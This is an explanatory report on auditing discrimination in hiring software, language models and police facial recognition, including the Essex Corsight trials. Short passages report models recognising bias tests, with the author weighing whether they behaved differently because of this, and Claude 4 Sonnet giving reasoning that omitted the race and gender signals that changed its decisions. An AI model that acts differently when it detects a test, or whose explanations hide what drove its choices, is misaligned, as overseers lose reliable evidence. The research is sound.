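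Kline and colleagues could partly test the class explanation, because names within each racial group also differ in the typical income and education of the parents who choose them. If employers were reacting to class, some Black names should have done worse than others. The researchers found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex, or between surnames of the same race. This is evidence against the class explanation, but it doesn't prove that class makes no difference. The typical class difference between Black and white names may also be larger than the differences within either group.

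Names can also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. This problem is easier to solve, because the tester can state the age. Kline and colleagues gave each applicant a random date of birth and a matching year of leaving school. This also let them test for age discrimination, and applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back.

A deeper objection is that it may be impossible to vary race while holding everything else constant. In a study of car dealerships by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, following a script and wearing similar clothes. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers matched the testers on age, education and attractiveness, but not on accent. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends that choice by arguing that accent is part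 of how people understand race. But clothes and manner may be part of it too. If so, matching them removes some of the discrimination the study was meant to measure.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has pressed this objection furthest. On this view, race is a social category made up of many meanings and relationships, so an experiment cannot isolate its effect as if it were a separate ingredient. Kohler-Hausmann still values audit studies because they describe treatment that people rightly recognise as wrong.

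The objection weakens any claim to have measured the effect of race itself, or how much discrimination a real Black applicant faces. It applies much less to the narrower claim that an employer treated applications with Black-sounding names worse. A tester often needs only that narrower kind of claim when evaluating software.

Testers can also hide information about real people instead of inventing people, so that nobody has to decide what it means for two people to be identical except for race. Some academic journals have randomly assigned papers to reviewers who either knew or did not know who had written them. An employer could run every real application through its software twice, with and without the name, and check whether any group's results change. The employer would still need group labels to compare the results, and hiding the name leaves other clues to an applicant's group, such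 as their college.

### What the matching removes

Matched pairs are much better at catching direct discrimination than indirect discrimination. Suppose a screener rejects every CV with a two-year gap in employment. In a matched-pair test for sex discrimination, both CVs have the gap or neither does, so the screener treats the man and the woman identically and passes. Among real applicants, the same rule could exclude many more women than men, because more women have taken time off to raise children.

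Bertrand and Mullainathan gave both applicants in each pair the same neighbourhood, so software that marked down applicants from mostly Black areas would have passed their test. To detect this bias, a tester has to compare selection rates among real applicants, with the difficulties described earlier, or deliberately vary the neighbourhood and check the racial makeup of each one.

The test also covers only the qualifications and hiring stage that the tester chose. Kline and colleagues note that it may miss bias in later interviews, or against applicants who are stronger or weaker than the invented ones.

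### Testing language models

Matched-pair tests are very cheap to run on language models. Kline and colleagues spent 13 months sending applications, while Morla and colleagues put the cost of a full run of their test, with 1,080 requests to a small commercial model, at about $2.20. Testers can give a model the same CV under dozens of names, and if they send each request separately, the model cannot compare the versions.

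Researchers run most of these tests in the laboratory and write the model's instructions, or prompt, themselves. A real employer would use a different prompt, attach a job description and probably have a recruiter look at the result.

Later tests followed the design of DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark by Alex Tamkin and colleagues. It varied the demographic details of people in 70 kinds of high-stakes decision, such as hiring and lending. The model's decisions favoured women and minorities, and telling it to ignore demographic characteristics largely removed these differences.

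Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduced the success of such instructions and then showed how easily they could fail. They changed the names on real information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. With little other context, the four freely downloadable models they tested had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points.

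They then added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study averaged about 12 points across the four warnings, and was up to 15 points with one of them.

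Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size. The effect also depended on hard-to-predict combinations of conditions. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back.

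A recruiter checking for discrimination would have found no sign of it in the models' written explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names is not a complete solution either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. That could have been a judgement about the colleges themselves, so the researchers looked inside the models:

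1. They recorded the models' internal activity on other text about people with Black and white names, and used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race.
2. While a model read a new résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages.
3. The gap between colleges shrank.

This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. The same intervention reduced every gap the researchers tested it on to less than 2.5 points, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The intervention requires access to a model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial service don't usually have.

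The study did not include detailed job descriptions or real recruiters, and the models it tested are now old. It still shows that testing a warning against bias in a bare prompt is a poor guide to how well the warning works in a longer one.

A model can also affect a decision that somebody else makes. Zollo and colleagues had several small models summarise 250 invented résumés for a hiring manager, using white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names on otherwise identical documents. The summaries for all four groups scored nearly equally on a standard measure of quality. The researchers then had another language model play the manager. It chose white applicants for interview at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic applicants when it used summaries by Llama-2-7B. The gap was much smaller when the researchers hid the names from the summariser and added them afterwards, so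 most of the problem seems to have come from the summaries. A simulated manager is weak evidence about real ones, but this example shows that equal summary quality does not guarantee equal decisions.

These gaps favoured white applicants, whereas the ones that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black applicants. Results in the wider literature are just as divided, perhaps partly because researchers ask their questions in different ways.

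### Changing the form of the question

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested that explanation. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

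The study used 12 invented profiles per domain and gave each one 40 different names, covering white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. It tested five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and two freely downloadable ones, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed. Including later additions, the study made 40,726 requests.

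Some of the rankings were obvious tests, with the same profile under four names. In the disguised tests, the four candidates had profiles of different quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list. None of these requests looked like a test of race on its own, but an effect of race would show up across the whole set.

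They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three domains and three answer formats, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The reversal did not appear. These are some of the gaps between Black and white names, where a positive rating gap favours Black names:

| Domain and format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
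| Lending, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Hiring, disguised ranking of four | 0.008 places | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The first two intervals exclude zero, but not by enough to remain significant after the correction. Black names may well have a small advantage in ratings, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

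The researchers also used equivalence tests to show which gaps were too large to fit the data. For hiring, the tests ruled out a gap between Black and white names of more than 0.084 rating points, just inside a margin of 0.090 taken from Lukk's study. In the rankings, they ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 places, against a margin of 0.067. The researchers disclose that the ranking result relies on 12,000 extra judgements, which they added after seeing that their first estimate was too imprecise.

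The study can't rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places in lending or triage, where it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 and 0.23 places or more, respectively. In hiring, it can't rule out a penalty of that size for Asian names, the group for which Lukk found it, because the study's narrow limit applies to Black names.

The researchers also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and those are close to the sizes in dispute.

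This study does not refute Karvonen and Marks, despite its narrow interval for yes-or-no decisions. Its prompts were only a few sentences long and contained no company details, like the bare prompts under which the older models had also looked nearly fair. The results do not show whether adding a company's careers page would create a gap in the newer models.

### When the test affects the answer

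The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from list order. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two effects was uncertain, so list order may not matter more than names do. But the order effect is large enough that researchers who always listed the white applicant first could mistake it for racial bias.

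When asked the purpose of a request that put four names on the same profile, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. They also gave all four candidates the same rank every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often, so the equal ranks don't show that the models were hiding a preference because they knew about the test. A model should give identical candidates identical ranks, and doing so doesn't show how it would rank candidates who differ.

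The disguise seems to have worked. When the researchers asked about the purpose of the disguised requests without listing possible answers, the models mentioned fairness or bias for only 2 per cent of them. When given a list, the models picked "fairness test" for 70 per cent, but the list itself had apparently suggested that answer, since they also picked it for 74 per cent of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison.

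Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in their own work. In a side experiment on the wording of the prompt, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one version. A fault in the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. In a large automated test, it is easy to get the order of the list or the mix of applications wrong, and either mistake can produce a convincing but false finding of discrimination.

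### Models acting as agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out several steps of a task instead of answering one question. AgentFairBench attempts to test whether this makes discrimination worse. It gave four models profiles in hiring, lending and triage, each in six versions with a name suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Depending on the condition, the model had to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or state whether to seek more information.

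Despite its name, the test covered only prompts that imitate an agent's work. Each condition was a single request to the model, which never used a tool or received any of the information it asked for. Gaps did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate, but that is weak evidence about agents that search the web or email applicants.

The researchers' first draft reported substantial disparity, and they later found that it was a statistical mistake. They had taken the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile and compared it with the difference between two runs of an identical request. A range over six scores is wider than a difference between two even when names have no effect, because there are more chances of an extreme score. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the averages are:

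- highest minus lowest of six scores: 2.53σ
- difference between two scores: 1.13σ
- ratio: 2.53 ÷ 1.13 = 2.25

The draft had found a ratio of about 2.4, almost exactly what noise alone would produce. The fair comparison is with the range of six noisy scores for the same version of a profile.

In the corrected analysis, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile to see how often chance would produce differences as large as those observed. Of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition, four showed a significant difference after correction, all of them in hiring. In all four, names suggesting white men had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. Morla and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about which group scores lowest, since the test only shows that some difference exists, and one near-significant result put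 Black men lowest.

Small differences in scores can still matter when many candidates are close to the threshold. In one of the four combinations, the model advanced 50 per cent of the white men and 65 per cent of the Black women. The impact ratio was 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb. However, with 24 profiles each run twice, the difference is only seven decisions out of 48.

### A screener that cannot judge

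A tool can pass a matched-pair test simply by ignoring the CV. If it gave every applicant 90 out of 100, it would treat Emily and Lakisha identically but would be useless for choosing between candidates.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked 13 versions of eight public chatbots to rate three invented résumés for finance, human resources and fraud-prevention jobs, under 18 names and with the name removed. For the finance and human resources jobs, the fast version of Grok showed no difference between its ratings for any racial or gender group and its ratings for the nameless résumé, which on that evidence made it the fairest of the 13.

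Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. These are two of the chatbots' scores for the human resources job:

| Résumé | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud-team manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Across all three jobs, the match between résumé and job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores. Grok's equal treatment of names was poor evidence of fairness, because Grok barely distinguished between candidates on any grounds. Testers can guard against this by including some candidates who should clearly fail and checking that the tool rejects them.

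The fast version of Gemini rated the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. A tester who compared only Black names with the nameless version would have reported a penalty for Black applicants, even though white men received a similar one.

### Letting a model write the test

Testers can also use language models to write the applications, but a model that writes a new CV for a disabled applicant may change the person's experience as well as adding the disability. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, try to prevent this by generating a neutral CV and then instructing the model to add one signal without changing the qualifications. They also recommend using models from different families to write and judge the CVs, since a model may prefer its own style. Most of the authors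 work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in cheap testing.

A model may not follow its instructions, so someone should still compare the finished CVs. In the paper's demonstration, with 100 base candidates and five jobs, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the chosen limits, but measures of movement within the ranking and of its overall quality produced some borderline warnings. One of these warnings was for the neutral version, which had no added signal. This suggests that such warnings need checking before anyone calls them bias.

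### What a matched-pair result licenses

A clear gap that persists across many pairs and several names shows that the signal changed the decisions. This is strong evidence that the system, as tested, discriminates directly, whichever group it favours. US employment law forbids employers to prefer Black applicants because of their race, just as it forbids them to prefer white applicants, so an employer could not dismiss as harmless the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found.

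Such evidence about a real employer is a good reason to investigate, but Kline and colleagues say it is unclear whether the statistics from an audit study alone would prove disparate treatment in court. A gap in a laboratory test of a language model is one step further from proof, because the employer may use a different prompt or a recruiter may overrule the model.

If a test finds no gap, the result applies only to the signals, prompt and answer format tested, and it doesn't rule out gaps too small for the test to detect. An employer should therefore ask the vendor to repeat the test with the employer's own prompt, job adverts and threshold, and with some deliberately unsuitable candidates. If the software processes applications from a live form, submitting invented applications through that form would also test the steps before and after the model.

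A vendor with results like those of Vohra and Ravikiran could say that Black and white names changed the rate of positive hiring decisions by no more than about half a percentage point, on average across five models with a short prompt. These results would not justify a claim that its product treats Black applicants fairly, because the test held schools, addresses and work histories constant, and these differ between real Black and white applicants.

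## Recorded footage and street trials: police facial recognition

A tester can change only the name on a CV but cannot alter a face in the same way, so tests of facial recognition need real people from each group, either walking past a camera or filmed earlier. Two research teams tested the software that Essex Police uses on the streets, one with recorded video and the other with live cameras. At the same threshold, the software found 89 per cent of the people being sought in the recorded video and 51 per cent with the live cameras.

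### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. In Essex, these include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people who may be breaching a court order, and missing people at risk. For each face, the software picks the most similar photograph and scores the similarity. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures before officers approach anyone. Essex Police has used a threshold of 55 out of 100 since August 2024.

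Testers report two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is how often the software correctly identifies people on the watchlist when they walk past. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- The false positive identification rate is how often the software raises an alert when people who aren't on the watchlist walk past.

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because each extra photograph is another chance of an accidental likeness. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) treats the false positive rate as proportional to the length of the list, as long as false alerts are rare. With about 180,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the rate was 0.17 per cent. With 1,800 photographs, the laboratory expects a rate of 1 in 57,000. The length of the list hardly affects the true positive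 rate.

National police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 faces in most deployments. Recent Essex deployments have averaged about 16,000 faces and eight alerts, so a system at that limit would add about 16 false alerts to each deployment, or two for every correct one. The real system has done far better, with 350 correct alerts and four false ones over 76 Essex deployments in which the cameras scanned 2.6 million faces, according to Jennings (2026) in *Equality impact assessment*.

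In normal use, the police can count false alerts, at least when officers check who someone is, but not the wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. This is the selective labels problem again. To measure these misses, both research teams recruited people, put their photographs on a watchlist and sent them past the cameras.

### The two tests

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, replayed video from 2022 through version 4 of Apollo, facial recognition software made by the Israeli company Corsight. The video came from five real police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff, and was first used in National Physical Laboratory (2023), a test of another supplier's software. Recruits, who were teenage police cadets and extras from acting agencies, mixed with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each.

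The laboratory ran the video once against each of two watchlists. The first contained the recruits' photographs and about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. The second left the recruits out, so any match for a recruit had to be false. The laboratory calculated a rate for each person and then averaged these rates within each group.

Essex Police commissioned Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey to run the second test. In February 2025 they sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment.

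| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Video recorded in July and August 2022 | Working cameras in February 2025 |
| People | 401 | 188 |
| Observations | 3,988 walks | 2,251 |
| Found at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Difference by ethnicity | Black 90.8%, Asian 90.7%, white 87.6%; not significant | About 10 more Black than white people found per 100; significant |
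| Difference by sex | Men 90.3%, women 88.4%; not significant | Men found more often |
| False matches | 7, involving 3 people | 6, of which 4 involved Black people |

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the Cambridge figure of 50.7 per cent, and Jennings gives the ten-point gap. GB News' *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* (2026) instead reported that Black people were 31 per cent more likely to be found than white people, which would mean a gap of nearly 15 points at an overall rate of 50.7 per cent.

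In the laboratory's test, the software found 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of white men, the highest and lowest rates among the six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The differences by ethnicity are therefore in the same direction in both tests, and the results differ mainly in how many people the software misses.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The gap between the tests is about 39 points, far larger than any variation within the laboratory's results. On its worst day, in Oxford Street, the software found 84 per cent.

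The recorded conditions were favourable. All five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers asked recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached. Chelmsford in February probably had weaker light and more hats and scarves. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, its public summary of the tests, reports that both studies found that conditions affected identification. Weather is therefore a reasonable partial explanation, but we can't tell from this how many of the 39 points it accounts for.

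The laboratory also used very good photographs, taken indoors in even light on the same day as the walks, with each person facing the camera. A real watchlist contains older pictures of people who have since aged or grown a beard, so 89 per cent is probably optimistic for police work. We can only guess whether photographs explain the Chelmsford result, because researchers who hire actors can easily take fresh pictures of them too.

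Counting rules may also be part of the explanation, though this too is conjecture. The laboratory used video from two cameras and merged the results when someone appeared in both. If each camera independently had a 67 per cent chance of identifying a person, two together would find about 89 per cent. Real cameras aren't independent, because a scarf hides a face from both. The Essex impact assessment does not give the Chelmsford trial's counting rules or number of cameras.

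The laboratory logged every walk by scanning a barcode on the person's badge and counted a walk with no detection as a miss, so it did not inflate its rate by ignoring faces that the software failed to detect. Its very large watchlist didn't raise the rate either, because more photographs mean more chances for the wrong one to score highest.

The two tests may have used different versions of the software. The laboratory tested Apollo 4. The impact assessment does not name the version used in Chelmsford, but it says that Corsight changed the algorithm after seeing the Cambridge results. A new version may score faces differently, so a threshold of 55 in one test might not be equivalent to 55 in the other.

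Results from an ordinary police deployment in Southend in October 2024 fit the Cambridge figure better. The software, set at a threshold of 55, raised five alerts, one of them false. When the police replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, the software matched four more people to the watchlist. Staff thought these matches looked right but could not be certain. If they were right, the software had found only four people at 55, compared with eight at 40. In the laboratory's test, the same change from 40 to 55 reduced the true positive rate only from 95 to 89 per cent. Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but faces on a real street may often score much closer to the threshold than the laboratory's recruits did.

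### The laboratory's fairness criterion

The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if any statistically significant difference between groups has only negligible consequences for the people affected. Under this definition, a difference of any size passes if it is not statistically significant, which could not happen in an equivalence test.

The published averages and standard errors show how much the verdict depends on this rule. The gap between Black and white men at threshold 55 is 7.8 points:

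1. The standard errors are 1.4 points for Black men and 2.1 for white men.
2. The standard error of the gap is √(1.4² + 2.1²), or about 2.5 points.
3. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 3 to 13 points.

A direct comparison of these two groups would be statistically significant. Picking the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results is a little unfair, but the gap would just remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs. The laboratory reported no significant difference because it tested all six groups together, and the four groups in the middle diluted the contrast. For Black and white people of both sexes combined, the gap is 3.2 points, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of white people to 7 in favour of Black people. That result is accurately described as "not significant", which is a much weaker claim than "equitable".

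The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons. This made it harder for the system to pass at threshold 55, so the lack of correction matters more for the results at threshold 40. If the eight tests at threshold 40 were corrected, the difference in true positive rates by ethnicity would no longer be significant, but the differences in false positive rates by sex, ethnicity and age would be.

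Location and date mattered slightly more than demographics. The rate ranged from 84 per cent in Oxford Street on 7 July to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, and the variation was significant. More Black recruits attended on 28 July than on other dates, so part of their apparent advantage may come from easier conditions that day. But each recruit took part on only one day, so the higher rate on 28 July could also reflect who attended. Comparing groups within each day would help separate the two effects, but the laboratory did not report this. Future testers could send the same mix of people to every location.

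There is even less evidence on false matches. The laboratory's rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55, presumably because she closely resembled someone in the custody photographs. In the Cambridge trial, four of the six false matches involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of observations. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If the six matches were independent, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If one actor caused several of them, as in the laboratory's test, the imbalance would be much less surprising. The Cambridge report called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as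 study finds racial bias*.

Essex Police's summary nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong even for the laboratory's report, which found large and significant differences at lower thresholds.

### How the threshold changes the disparities

The laboratory's results at other thresholds are more informative than its conclusion about the threshold of 55. The false alert rates below are for the watchlist of about 180,000 photographs.

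| Threshold | White men found | Black men found | False alerts, white people | False alerts, Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94% | 99% | 0.30% | 6.98% |
| 45 | 92% | 97% | 0.12% | 3.52% |
| 50 | 89% | 96% | 0.00% | 1.71% |
| 55 | 86% | 94% | 0.00% | 0.54% |
| 60 | 83% | 92% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| 63 | 80% | 87% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

No setting in the table is best for everyone. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 shrinks the gap between Black and white men on the watchlist from about 8 points to 4.5, but it widens the gap in false alerts for people who aren't on it. Black women are the worst affected, with a false alert rate of 10.2 per cent at threshold 40, compared with 0.2 per cent for white women.

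The verdict also depends on the length of the watchlist. At threshold 50, the laboratory expects false alerts for 0.267 per cent of Black women with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and for 0.027 per cent with 1,800. The national limit is 0.1 per cent (1 in 1,000), so the laboratory judged the software inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. Black women would still get more false alerts than white women with the shorter list, but the laboratory considers the difference tolerable if the rate is low enough.

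With a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, the laboratory's criterion allows a threshold of 50 or even 45, and Essex watchlists hold about 2,000 on average. The laboratory's report therefore does not necessarily conflict with the Cambridge team's recommendation of a threshold below 55, though many readers took it as an argument against that.

Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, whether to change the threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the software would miss more dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 was possible, but he thought finding 1.7 per cent more people was not necessarily worth 0.23 per cent more false alarms.

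The second figure applies to the laboratory's list of 180,000 photographs. With a list of 2,000, a lower threshold would add about one false alert per 39,000 faces, or one every two or three deployments. The laboratory's figures imply that the police would also find one extra wanted person every six or seven deployments, so the adviser's doubts still look reasonable. The street evidence is more favourable to a lower threshold. Essex has recorded about a twelfth of the false alerts expected from the laboratory's rates, and the Southend replay suggests that a lower threshold might find many more people.

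A threshold is also specific to one product. Essex Police originally said it would set its software at "0.6 or above" to equalise false positive rates, but Biometric Update reports that this figure came from the laboratory's test of software by NEC, a different company. The police had also relied on figures from Corsight, which said an American government laboratory had found its algorithm the least biased of those tested. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the American laboratory held no information to support the claim.

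### Is being found more often a harm?

The laboratory distinguished three groups. People who aren't on the watchlist may fear a false alert. People on the list who walk past the camera may care about unequal chances of being identified, and people on the list who are somewhere else could be falsely recorded at the scene. The laboratory focused mainly on the first group, since a false alert can lead a police officer to question somebody who has done nothing wrong.

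Bland is more concerned about the second group. He told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if Black, and that this called for further investigation. Police could treat people unfairly by enforcing a good law mostly against one group, even if everyone they arrested was guilty and had no right to escape. If 100 Black and 100 white suspects passed the Chelmsford cameras, the police would have the chance to arrest about ten more of the Black suspects. Those arrests would then enter the records that later decisions rely on, as in the earlier example of welfare investigators who looked harder in one part of a city.

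Unlike a suspect, a missing person benefits from being recognised. Essex watchlists include people at risk of harm, and the system would be less likely to find a missing white teenager than a missing Black one. The victims of white suspects whom the cameras miss also lose out. Making the system worse at recognising Black people would help none of these people, so the sensible remedy is to make it better at recognising everyone else.

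Who is on the watchlist may matter more than either error rate. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the police use the technology disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities. Equal error rates across groups would not prevent this, because the police choose the watchlist and the location. The laboratory notes that the watchlist can also affect false alerts. Its own list had equal numbers from each group, but Essex Police does not routinely record the demographics of its lists, so the laboratory's false alert rates may not apply in Essex.

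Essex Police also examined its past deployments and reported no disparity in what followed an alert. Such data can show whether officers arrest one group more readily after an alert, but they leave out everyone the software missed. A second Cambridge study, of more than 40 real deployments, has the same limit. It recorded 123 interventions, 48 arrests and one mistaken intervention, according to *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software*.

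### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Its public summary attributes the pause to the Cambridge results. The impact assessment mentions those results too, but it also links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days:

- On 18 August, the software matched someone to a tiny image file that it should have rejected.
- On 23 August, it matched someone to a picture of reasonable quality, with a score of 55.19, just above the threshold.
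- On 26 August, it matched someone to a side view of a missing child, with a score of 75.46. The image file was more than twice the recommended minimum size.

Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all its false alerts, an explanation that fits the first of these cases better than the other two. The third case shows what a laboratory test can miss. No false alert in the laboratory scored above 61, so a threshold of 63 appeared to eliminate them. But the laboratory's recruits and watchlist did not include this child's side-on photograph, and no threshold in the laboratory's table would have stopped the alert.

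After the pause, the police raised the minimum size of a face on camera from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for faces in watchlist photographs. Corsight said it had reduced the disparity in identification rates and was working on further improvements.

The independent Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, discussed the conflicting studies that November. It told the police not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. It also recommended regular testing suited to the local community. Essex Police says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its summary does not explain the gap between 89 and 51 per cent.

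Deployments resumed in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55. Under Essex Police's procedure (2026), the authorising officer ordinarily chooses a threshold at which testers have detected no bias, but may choose a lower one if the intelligence justifies it. The default has the same weakness as the laboratory's criterion, and the exception allows the police to use the settings at which the laboratory found the largest differences in false alerts.

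The most favourable results since then come from Corsight. In an announcement covered by Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the company reported 22 deployments, 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. Essex Police's own web page has listed figures for 16 deployments, apparently from the same period. These total about 281,000 faces, 145 alerts and 44 arrests, with no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention".

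A run without false matches is encouraging but proves little about the effect of the changes. At the earlier rate of four false alerts in 2.6 million faces, the police would expect about half a false alert in 353,000 faces, and would see none 58 per cent of the time. These totals also include no identification rates or breakdown by ethnicity, so they can't show whether the disparity that Cambridge found has gone.

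The police plan to review alerts and interventions every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. They would learn more by repeating the Chelmsford trial with the current software, in summer and winter, and with watchlist photographs of the age and quality they normally use. If they saved the video, with the actors' consent, the laboratory could test each new version of the software on it. Any differences in the results would then come from the software, because the faces, weather and cameras would be the same.

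### The Police National Database

The dispute over the Police National Database involved different software and a different task. Officers use this software to search custody photographs for a face from an existing picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera. It returns possible matches for someone to check.

The National Physical Laboratory tested this software too. At one of the lower settings, the false positive identification rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

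Liberty Investigates and the Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year. After an earlier laboratory review in 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the disparity. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent.

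That drop hindered investigators. Some of the missing matches would have been correct, but others would have pointed to innocent people, so the drop doesn't measure how many offenders investigators missed as a result. To weigh the decision properly, the police would have needed to know how many correct and wrong matches disappeared for each group.

An officer reviewing matches at a desk can dismiss a wrong one, so a low threshold is less dangerous than it would be if every match led to an arrest. But this check can fail, as it did in a case Wilding and Booth describe. Police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

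The Home Office acknowledged the bias in December 2025. Morning Star's *Tests reveals racial bias in police facial recognition technology* wrongly described the software as checking live footage from street cameras, as systems like the one in Essex do. The laboratory's figures for the database apply neither to Corsight's software nor to every setting of the database software. The chiefs' council changed the disparity twice in two months by raising the threshold and then lowering it, without changing the algorithm. A force that publishes a fairness result should therefore also publish the threshold and watchlist length, and test again before changing either.

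## Shadow runs and live pilots: Amsterdam's welfare model

The two tests of the Essex software used different people and cameras, so it was hard to explain why their results differed. Amsterdam came closer to a like-for-like comparison when it tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city first ran the model on eleven months of applications without letting the results affect decisions, and found bias. It adjusted the model until it looked fair, then used it on new applications, where it was biased in the opposite direction.

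The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to do better. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had earlier found bias in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, gives the technical analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

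### How Smart Check worked

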